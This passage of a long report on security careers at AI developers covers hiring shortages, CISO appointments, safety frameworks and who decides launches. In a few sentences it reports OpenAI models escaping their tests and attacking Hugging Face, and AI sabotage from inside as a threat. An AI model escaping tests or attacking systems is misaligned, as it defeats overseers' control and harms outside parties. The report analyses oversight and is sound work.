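The work also dates quickly. A defence built around how companies serve models this year may be useless after the next design change, and some prototypes will never be used. Skills in cryptography, hardware and access control should last longer than knowledge of a particular model. Chaver argues that security work depends less on how an AI works inside than some other safety research does, so it would still be useful if today's kind of model fell out of use.

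### Starting without experience

80,000 Hours prefers experienced people partly because security takes long practice, and partly because the leaders of AI safety organisations often know a lot about AI but little about security. These leaders need a colleague who can correct them, which a beginner can't do. A beginner would also have nobody there to learn from.

80,000 Hours suggests starting by quickly becoming expert in a narrow subject, such as one method of verifying hardware or one technique for controlling AI. It also suggests joining a research fellowship such as MATS, Astra or SPAR, or working with a leading academic group. It names Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, as well as individual researchers such as Dawn Song and Yisroel Mirsky.

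Students can specialise through a project without giving up a broad degree. Harper Gibbs, an undergraduate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Arizona, had researched hardware security before he joined ERA Fellowship's summer 2026 programme (*Our Summer 2026 Fellows*). His project there was about verifying what happens when a computer moves a model's working memory off the main chip to save space.

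Fellowships can offer beginners the supervision that a small employer may not. MATS's *Stream overview* for the winter 2026 cohort listed AI systems security among the subjects of Kristian Rönn, co-founder of Lucid Computing. But thousands of people are competing for these places, and the organisations that hire afterwards increasingly want staff who can work without much help.

For most beginners, paid technical work is therefore a better plan than waiting for a fellowship, and the job doesn't need "security" in the title. Many people in security began as system administrators or software engineers. DasSarma's years of running computers for academics look like excellent preparation for protecting an AI laboratory.

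Beginners should be more careful about general consulting. *Information security become a hacker not a consultant* describes a year in a junior job at a large consultancy, spent on five projects. It says that some of the paperwork helped clients, but that it wasn't worth the time. One person's year is a small sample, and other consultancies do serious technical work. As a precaution, applicants can ask at the interview what the last junior recruit built, broke or repaired in their first six months.

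## Why developers struggle to hire senior security people

Employers compete for a small number of senior security people, even though beginners struggle to find places. Low pay helps explain Open Philanthropy's failed search for a security expert. Frontier developers pay far more, but employers often want decades of experience, which few people have.

### How 20,000 people become 30

A developer hiring a senior security person usually wants someone who has defended a system against state hackers, worked on computing at the scale of the largest cloud providers, learned how companies train and run models, and led a team. The candidate also has to pass vetting, live in the right place or move there, and want to work for that company.

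Suppose 20,000 people hold senior security jobs. All the numbers in this illustration are invented.

| Filter | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Has defended against state hackers | 10% | 2,000 |
| Has worked at cloud scale | 20% | 400 |
| Understands machine learning systems | 30% | 120 |
| Can lead a team | 25% | 30 |

Each of these requirements looks reasonable, but together they rule out 99.85% of the candidates. If 90% of the remaining 30 pass vetting, half of those can work near the office, and 30% of those want the job, about four people are left, and every other developer is looking for them too.

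Multiplying the shares assumes that the filters are unrelated. In practice, states constantly attack the clouds that Google, Amazon and Microsoft run, so many of those companies' staff have both cloud experience and experience defending against states. But someone who spent 20 years at an intelligence agency may never have worked on a commercial cloud. The next table changes only how common cloud experience is among the 2,000 people who have defended against states.

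| Share of the 2,000 with cloud experience | People left after all four filters |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7 or 8 |
| 20% (no connection) | 30 |
| 60% | 90 |

A strong overlap triples the pool, but the extra people may be harder to recruit. Anyone who has protected a giant cloud provider from state attackers probably has a good job already, with valuable shares they would lose by leaving. If only 10% of the 90 want to move, instead of 30%, the developer is back to about four candidates.

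The employer can also change the filters. Teaching machine learning to new staff instead of requiring it raises the number of candidates from 30 to 100. Dividing the job between two people helps even more, because each can come from a much larger group. If the filters are unrelated, 500 people have defended against states and can lead, and 1,200 have worked at cloud scale and understand machine learning.

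### Who took the top jobs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both managed to recruit experienced security chiefs. Anthropic replaced its first CISO, Jason Clinton, with Vitaly Gudanets, who had been a vice-president of security engineering at Google before running security at Netflix, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. When OpenAI appointed Dane Stuckey, he said he would work alongside Matt Knight, its existing head of security, SecurityWeek reported.

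| Person | Appointment | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Clinton | Anthropic's first CISO, April 2023; later deputy CISO | More than a decade at Google |
| Dane Stuckey | OpenAI's CISO, October 2024 | CISO of Palantir, a data company with many government customers |
| Vitaly Gudanets | Anthropic's CISO, 2025 | Over a decade at Google, then nearly four years as Netflix's CISO |
| Alex Stamos | Cognition's CISO, September 2026 | Security chief at Yahoo and Facebook, then senior posts at security companies |

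Clinton stayed on under Gudanets, so Anthropic gained a senior person without losing one. His job had also been very broad. Databricks lists detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT among the areas he oversees. Both companies have had two senior security people at once, which is roughly the arrangement the illustration supports, although neither has said that a shortage of candidates was the reason.

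Both companies have lost prominent people over safety in recent years, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). But the people whose departures made headlines in autumn 2026 were safety researchers, so their departures are weak evidence of how long security chiefs stay.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory could draw on their parent companies' large security departments, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to build theirs from almost nothing. Both companies also need experienced specialists below the CISO, and these roles may be the hardest to fill. When Gudanets arrived, Anthropic was still looking for people in incident response, cloud security architecture, and software that isolates programs on a shared machine, according to The Stack.

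Stamos's choice shows that developers also have to compete with AI companies that don't train the largest models. On 29 September he announced that he was joining Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In the announcement, he said that AI's safety and security problems were real but fixable, and that it was time to "get to work instead of freaking out". Constantin reported that Stamos plans to defend the company and help it build security products, including tools that modernise old business software. Stamos was already hiring, so Cognition will be competing for other people too.

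A frontier developer can offer someone like him more money, but guarding one company's weights won't do much for the school districts and small banks he wants to help. His stated reasons don't suggest that he turned down a frontier developer or that he dislikes these companies. In June he had signed an open letter arguing that a ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 hurt defenders more than hackers.

Developers' security teams also compete with other parts of their own companies for senior people. Anthropic has advertised a customer-facing job that involves helping the sales team and advising on products. It requires at least ten years in cybersecurity and previous experience as a CISO, deputy CISO or equivalent. OpenAI has looked for someone to build and lead its cybersecurity sales organisation. These are only two posts, but each could take a person who might otherwise have protected models.

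### Which explanations hold up

The pool of candidates is small, although people often cite the wrong number for it. Chaver's estimate of about 120 covers only people already in the field, whereas developers can recruit from the whole security profession. Chaver also points out that organisations developing new defences need attackers as skilled as a state's to test them. Very few people have learned those skills outside an intelligence agency.

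Higher pay elsewhere does little to explain why developers struggle to hire senior security people, though it is a good explanation for why non-profits and governments do. Anthropic's salaries are high enough to compete, and it hired its CISO from Netflix, which is known for paying well. Banks and big technology companies can still attract candidates with a familiar job, a settled team and fewer emergencies. Someone with children at school in New York may not move to San Francisco for a higher salary.

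Doubts about an employer's safety record probably put some candidates off. But Bengio's appeal to leave the developers and OpenAI's dismissal of three critics both involved safety researchers, and no good public evidence shows that either made security people refuse jobs. A bad record might also attract someone who wants to improve it.

Military work could also attract some candidates and deter others. In November 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the US Army, to advise on using AI to strengthen national and cyber security. That may deter engineers who object to working with armed forces. It is unlikely to trouble people from the NSA or Palantir, who are the most likely to have fought state hackers.

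The evidence is much stronger for conflict with colleagues who want to move fast. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation republished by The Straits Times and based partly on the e-mails. A senior candidate who reads that story will reasonably wonder whether anyone would listen to them.

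Both sides in such conflicts have valid concerns. OpenAI has acknowledged that its tighter security after the summer's incidents was costly and delayed frontier research. Open working habits also help developers recruit researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The restrictions that would persuade a good security chief to join might therefore deter good researchers. This evidence shows that the conflict exists, but not how many candidates the companies have lost because of it.

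Fear of blame plausibly deters candidates, because nobody yet knows how to stop the strongest states. If a developer has a 10% chance each year of a serious breach that becomes public, a security chief who stays four years has a 34% chance of being in charge when one happens (1 − 0.9⁴), even after doing the job well. The daily work is also daunting. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

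Candidates often think of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, whom a federal jury convicted in 2022 for covering up a breach, not for failing to prevent it. An honest CISO has much less to fear from prosecutors than from a board looking for someone to dismiss. A candidate can reduce the danger of dismissal by asking the chief executive to sign a written list of the risks the company has decided to accept, and a refusal would help the candidate judge the job.

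Finding interviewers who can judge security skill is mainly a problem for organisations hiring their first expert. Open Philanthropy had this problem, and the leaders of small AI safety groups often do. Large developers already employ people who can assess candidates, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessment methods only moderately predict job performance. Employers may reject some excellent people and then conclude that none applied.

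Even a developer with good interviewers can test for the wrong skills. Anthropic's opening coding test suits applicants who will write software all day, but someone who has spent ten years leading investigations may fail it and still be the best person to run a response team.

### A shortage, or a decision not to pay for security?

OpenAI's experience gives a good deal of support to the sceptical view that developers could find the people if they cared enough. The two employees who complained about monitoring already worked there, so the company had both the people and the warning. It also found far more staff for security after a serious incident. Thibault Sottiaux, the product executive who moved a quarter of its production engineers in August, has also taken charge of securing its internal systems, AsiaOne reported. The company's priorities changed only partly, though, because it paused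 some training but kept working on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026).

A company that spends billions on computing could afford to pay senior security people more. Paying 20 of them an extra $1 million a year each would cost $20 million. The same amount would keep 10,000 chips running for about six weeks at $2 an hour per chip, the price assumed earlier for a training run.

But higher pay mostly moves existing experts from one employer to another. If Anthropic hires Google's best cloud security engineers, it weakens a company whose data centres run Claude. Higher pay brings new people into the field only slowly, because it takes years to learn how states attack. The sceptic is therefore right that most individual companies could hire more senior people if they made it a priority, but developers as a whole still face a shortage over the next year or two.

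Employers' requirements affect hiring as well as the pay they offer. Requiring everyone to work in San Francisco excludes many good candidates, and so does requiring one person to have every skill. Some of these requirements have good reasons behind them, but a company that refuses to reconsider any of them is partly responsible for its shortage of candidates.

### What employers can do about it

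Moving ordinary engineers to security is the quickest remedy, and the only one a developer has publicly tried on a large scale. EconoTimes reported that, according to OpenAI, 25% of its product engineers took part in its previous "security sprint", a concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses. This is probably the reassignment that AsiaOne's source described. If so, many of the engineers may since have returned to their old work.

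These engineers know the company's code, so they can repair it faster than a newcomer. They need a few experienced people to decide what to fix first, and someone has to maintain the repairs after the sprint ends. Suppose one senior person can direct ten engineers. A company with five senior people can then use 50 engineers well, but if it assigns 500, most will have to decide for themselves what to fix.

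Contractors can supply skills that a company needs only occasionally. For its next sprint, OpenAI has brought in researchers from Cathedral, a security company, who will use OpenAI's own models to attack its defences. OpenAI also plans to more than quadruple its rewards to outsiders who report critical flaws. Both measures should reveal weaknesses without anyone having to leave their job. But finding flaws is already easier than fixing them, so the company's own engineers may have more flaws to fix and no more time to fix them. Contractors who see the most sensitive systems also need the same vetting as staff.

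Buying a firm brings in a team that already works well together. In October 2026 Anthropic acquired Opaque Systems, which had turned its research on confidential computing into technology that businesses were already using with AI (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Hiring those specialists one at a time would probably have taken much longer. But Opaque's products protect sensitive data that customers give to AI systems, so its staff may spend more time on that than on guarding model weights. An acquisition can also deprive other developers of a supplier, and the new staff may leave once their shares have vested.

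Training people from within is slower but enlarges the pool. An experienced cloud engineer could spend two years as deputy to someone who has dealt with state hackers, then lead a team. This requires the senior person to have time to teach. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes how a shortage of experienced AI safety researchers leads organisations to hire people who need little supervision, which gives juniors fewer chances to gain experience. The same could easily happen in security teams. A developer can avoid this by making teaching part of a senior person's job and judging them on it. Chaver says Coefficient Giving is interested in funding training for security engineers on AI risk, the part of the job they can learn fastest.

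Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, suit people who don't want to leave a government agency or cloud company permanently. A six-month visitor could review a design or train a team, but would be a poor choice to run a three-year programme. Lending staff between competitors is also awkward, because a Google engineer on loan to Anthropic would return knowing how Anthropic protects its models, and perhaps how it builds them.

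Remote work would let more candidates through the location filter. If 90% of suitable people could take the job instead of half, the four candidates in the illustration would become seven. Remote staff can design systems, review code and investigate many alerts, but they cannot search a conference room or inspect a server. RAND's highest level of protection for algorithmic insights also rules out remote work on those secrets. A developer could still divide a senior job so that a person in Denver designs the defences and a colleague in San Francisco handles the secrets.

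## How much authority security staff have

A developer has to decide what its security staff can do without asking anyone. Most can lock a suspicious account or reject a risky code change, but far fewer can delay a launch. A senior job title doesn't guarantee that power.

Authority comes from several places, and someone may have plenty of one kind and almost none of another.

| Source | What it lets security staff do | How it can fall short |
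|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Take a problem to someone who can fix it | The same person is responsible for the release date |
| Budget | Build protections instead of recommending them | Borrowed engineers go back to their old teams |
| Power to block a launch | Hold a model back until it is secure | A more senior executive can overrule them |
| Control of access | Refuse or withdraw permissions | Exceptions pile up |
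| Route to the board | Go over an executive's head | The executive finds out and resents it |
| Legal duties | Point to a rule the company can't waive | Many rules only require the company to publish a plan |
| Protection for objectors | Complain without losing their jobs | It is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone |

Control of access is often the most useful kind of authority from day to day, because staff can act before anyone has time to argue. Under OpenAI's August 2026 rule, a serious alert about an AI agent stopped the agent's work unless staff could show within half an hour that the alert was false. Nobody had to persuade an executive when an alert came in, but executives had to agree to the rule beforehand, and they can presumably withdraw it.

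### Who decides that security is good enough

The developers' frontier safety frameworks are the best public evidence of who makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews each model's dangerous abilities and the protections around it. The group can recommend a launch, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protection. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying.

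At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide jointly. The officer, a staff member, also interprets the policy and checks that it has enough resources. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | The company's own experts, usually with outside feedback |
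| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Demand information and reverse a decision | See the decision afterwards; approve it first if the case rests largely on rivals' models being risky too |
| Who changes the policy | The leadership, after advice from the group | The board, on a proposal from the two decision-makers |

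Neither document gives the head of security a veto. OpenAI's security chief may well sit on the advisory group, but the framework doesn't reserve a place for them. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, that responds to Californian and European rules. The security chief is one of several leaders who can propose changes to it, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left approval to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, and Meta's left it to a leadership team.

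Suppose a security engineer finds, a week before a launch, that nobody is monitoring an outbound connection from the weights storage. At OpenAI, the advisory group could recommend a delay, but the chief executive could launch anyway unless the board's committee heard about it in time. At Anthropic, the engineer would need to convince one of two people, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

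It is reasonable for a chief executive to have the final say, because somebody has to weigh security against everything else the company does. A security chief with an absolute veto might also use it too often, because the security department isn't blamed for late products. But the person who accepts the risk also gains most from the launch. A written record of who accepted which risks would help, and OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the group's advice and reasoning.

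The frameworks can still constrain what companies do. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has worked out which safeguards and security controls such a model needs. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out such abilities. Restricting the work was consistent with the framework if the stricter controls were strong enough for a Critical model, and the leadership again makes that judgment.

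Anthropic goes much further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer will probably need controls that restrain even its chief executive. Security staff would then have to enforce rules against the person who can dismiss them. Anthropic has not promised to adopt such controls unilaterally.

Neither framework specifies who can grant exceptions to individual controls, such as letting a research team skip one for a month, so managers or security engineers probably decide. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, but usually in its next risk report, which may be months later.

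Exceptions to a security standard accumulate. A company that grants ten a month has about 30 in force at any time if each lasts three months, and about 120 if each lasts a year. A security chief who can set expiry dates therefore has more influence over how well the company is actually protected than one who only approves the written standard. In 2024, Anthropic had plans, which it described as non-binding, to have its security team review infrastructure changes. These reviews would give the team a say when many exceptions begin.

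### What happened to the warnings at OpenAI

The two OpenAI employees who complained about the monitoring of model tests reached top executives easily but could not make anyone fix the problem. The executives put the release schedule first, and the employees told the *New York Times* (republished in Business Standard) that the company added no security measures in response. Months later, the models attacked Hugging Face.

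Employees also told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its CISO, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, while chief executive Sam Altman is not deeply involved. This comes from *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the investigation. A CISO gains a lot from working closely with a president who can allocate staff and money. But the president also wants products to ship, and would presumably win a disagreement. If the employees are right, Altman, who has the final say under the framework, hears about most security problems second-hand.

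OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when outside researchers find flaws. He added that the company had slowed some of its research and needed to improve faster. But several outside researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed staff messages and users' chats. It did fix the login fault in the Hacktron case within about 14 hours.

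Sources in Reuters's November report on years of staff complaints to leaders and the board also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI says its internal tools now get regular reviews. Spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company's recent actions "show that programme doing its job" (AsiaOne). That fairly describes finding the hidden recorder within about two days, but it is less convincing about the test environments, because the company had been warned months before the attack.

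The August reorganisation at OpenAI shows that the authority to expand security lay with a product executive, Thibault Sottiaux. By reassigning a quarter of the production engineers, he could give security more people in a month than most security chiefs could hire in years. OpenAI deserves credit for doing so, but a security chief who depends on borrowed engineers has to ask for them again after every crisis.

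These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, although the *New York Times* saw the e-mails. Two news organisations found similar complaints about different parts of the company, so it is hard to attribute them all to one bad decision. Other developers may have had the same arguments without anyone telling a reporter.

### A memo to the board

An earlier dispute at OpenAI concerned how staff could reach the board. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models. Executives told the staff that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*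 (2024).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future systems at OpenAI and later wrote *Situational Awareness*, sent the board a memo about the danger of theft by China and other states. He considered the company's protection of weights and secrets "egregiously insufficient". He says human resources then gave him a formal warning (Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*).

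OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. By his account, the leak OpenAI cited was a document about future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, but the company also told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason. He told an interviewer that the board had "hassled leadership about security" after reading the memo, NDTV reported. OpenAI said his concerns "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the 2023 break-in and told the board about it before he joined, according to CryptoSlate.

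Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. The company may have had more than one reason, and the alleged leak makes its motive hard to prove either way, as with the three safety researchers it fired in 2026. If Aschenbrenner is right, going to the board worked in that the directors read the memo and pressed the executives, but it didn't protect him.

OpenAI has since changed its oversight by creating a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, led by Altman (Fortune, 2024). A chief executive can't do much to check his own decisions, and Altman left the committee that September. Its early members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, who would have understood a warning about foreign spies better than most directors.

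In June 2024, current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter asking for better protection for whistleblowers. One of the organisers said in a *New York Times* article, republished by the NZ Herald, that several OpenAI employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report a possible breach anonymously and choose between recipients, one of whom must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary of reports every quarter, including those the company found to be wrong. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. These are good rules, but they only cover breaches of the policy, not a security engineer's concern that the policy itself requires too little.

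### When a company relaxes its own standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded every insider working for a state, and every insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

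Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. At this level, it mainly feared that models would help large numbers of people with little training make biological or chemical weapons. It thought these people were more likely to get past a model's safeguards with a jailbreak than to steal a model. It also argued that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the danger. For models that could do a junior researcher's work, it worried more about AI sabotaging the company from inside than about stolen weights.

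The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, because a jailbreak can spread online in a day and needs no accomplice inside the company. But an insider could also post the weights online, and Anthropic could not fix a stolen copy the way it can fix a safeguard. The small number of employees is a weaker reason, since a single employee could steal the weights. It is also unclear how small the number was. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) put it at 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included staff at cloud companies, whereas people who read the policy had expected 50 to 100.

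The practical loss may have been smaller than the wording suggests. The standard still had to stop criminals who take over a privileged employee's account, and two-person approval hinders them in much the same way as it hinders a dishonest employee. However, the employee is more likely to persuade a colleague to approve the request.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision. A developer learns most about a model just before releasing it, so a late change can be a sensible response to new information. But that is also when failing to meet a standard is most disruptive. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had met the old version on 13 May, so they could not tell whether the new wording made little difference to the launch or spared the company a delay or expensive temporary measures.

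The useful test is whether the company would have made the same change with no launch approaching. Outsiders can't observe that directly, but a developer could provide evidence by publishing the new text together with an assessment of whether it met the old requirement. It could also give a month's notice so that critics and its own staff have time to object. Anthropic's current policy requires board approval for changes but lets the company publish them on the day they take effect. The May 2025 decision was defensible with respect to biological weapons but badly timed, and a security engineer at the company would have had good reason to ask for the assessment.

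Anthropic's later changes have tended to relax what it must achieve while requiring it to report more. In February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause if protection was inadequate, which Williams and Freund trace back to the first version of the policy. It now publishes risk reports, and in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, the power to demand an outside review of them. Security staff can cite a reporting duty when they argue for a pause, but a duty to pause would have spared them from having to win that argument.

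Security can also conflict with accountability. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to show the full risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share widely. The change makes sense for security, but it leaves fewer people able to notice that a report is wrong.

### What outside rules add

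California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks, as CIO Dive noted. They must publish how they protect unreleased model weights from tampering and theft by outsiders or insiders, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own published framework. A security engineer can therefore tell an executive that skipping a promised control may be illegal, which is a stronger argument than saying it is unwise. Unfortunately, the law also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less in the framework.

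The law sets no minimum level of protection. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the explanation may come after the change. A theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign state might never have to be reported. The law's special protection for whistleblowers covers staff who deal with the risk of critical incidents, and mainly applies to catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. Someone who guards model weights may be covered, but almost certainly not for a complaint about a badly configured payroll system.

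Of the outside rules, the European Union's code of practice for general AI models helps a security chief most, because it covers budget and responsibility as well as published plans. Under its chapter on safety and security, developers should decide which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The chapter also lists measures such as staff vetting and independent security tests. Developers should assign responsibility for managing risks, give the people responsible enough resources, and report a serious breach, including the theft of model weights, within about five days.

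The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. METR (2025) published an example framework based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, which a candidate could compare with an employer's own framework. OpenAI's governance framework covers both the code and SB 53, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

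The White House Accord is vaguer about security. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and "internal controls" could include limits on access to weights or cover only the approval process for a launch. Until the standards appear, a security chief can't count on the auditors for support.

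Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR staff such access in October 2026. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, said the company could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. OpenAI began embedded assessments in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

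All four organisations specialise in how AI models behave and work internally. They are well placed to notice that nobody is monitoring a test, which is what the two OpenAI employees complained about. They are much less likely to find a security flaw that a Chinese intelligence officer could use. A security team would need different assessors for that, perhaps people who used to attack networks for a government. The assessors also create work for the security team, because anyone with an employee's access is another person a spy could recruit.

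### What a candidate should ask

Candidates have the most bargaining power before they sign, so that is the time to find out how much authority a post carries.

| Question | The case behind it | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can launch a model that I have said isn't secure enough, and where do they record the decision? | OpenAI's chief executive can accept the remaining risk | "That would never happen here" |
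| When did security last delay a release, and by how long? | Executives put the release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings | Nobody can think of an example |
| How many engineers will report to me permanently? | A product executive lent OpenAI's security effort a quarter of the engineers | "You can borrow people when you need them" |
| What can my team shut down without asking? | OpenAI's August rule paused agents by default | Everything needs an executive's approval |
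| How many exceptions are open, and when do they expire? | Neither framework names who can grant them | The company doesn't keep a list |
| Which attackers has the company decided not to stop, and who approved that? | Anthropic's change of May 2025 | Different people name different attackers |
| Can I speak to directors without an executive present? | Aschenbrenner's memo | "Send it to your manager, who will pass it on" |
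| Will the outside auditors examine security, and can I talk to them alone? | The Accord and the embedded assessors | They will look only at how models behave |

An employer may reasonably refuse to tell a stranger how many exceptions to its security rules are open, but it can describe how someone gets one. It helps to ask the security chief, a research manager and an engineer who has been there for a year the same question, because only the engineer is likely to know how exceptions are handled on a Friday night before a launch. Former employees can be more open, though some will have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

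Some of these questions are only for senior candidates. A junior engineer won't get private meetings with the board and can do good work without them. Junior candidates benefit most from knowing what the team can shut down and whether the manager has ever won an argument about a release date.
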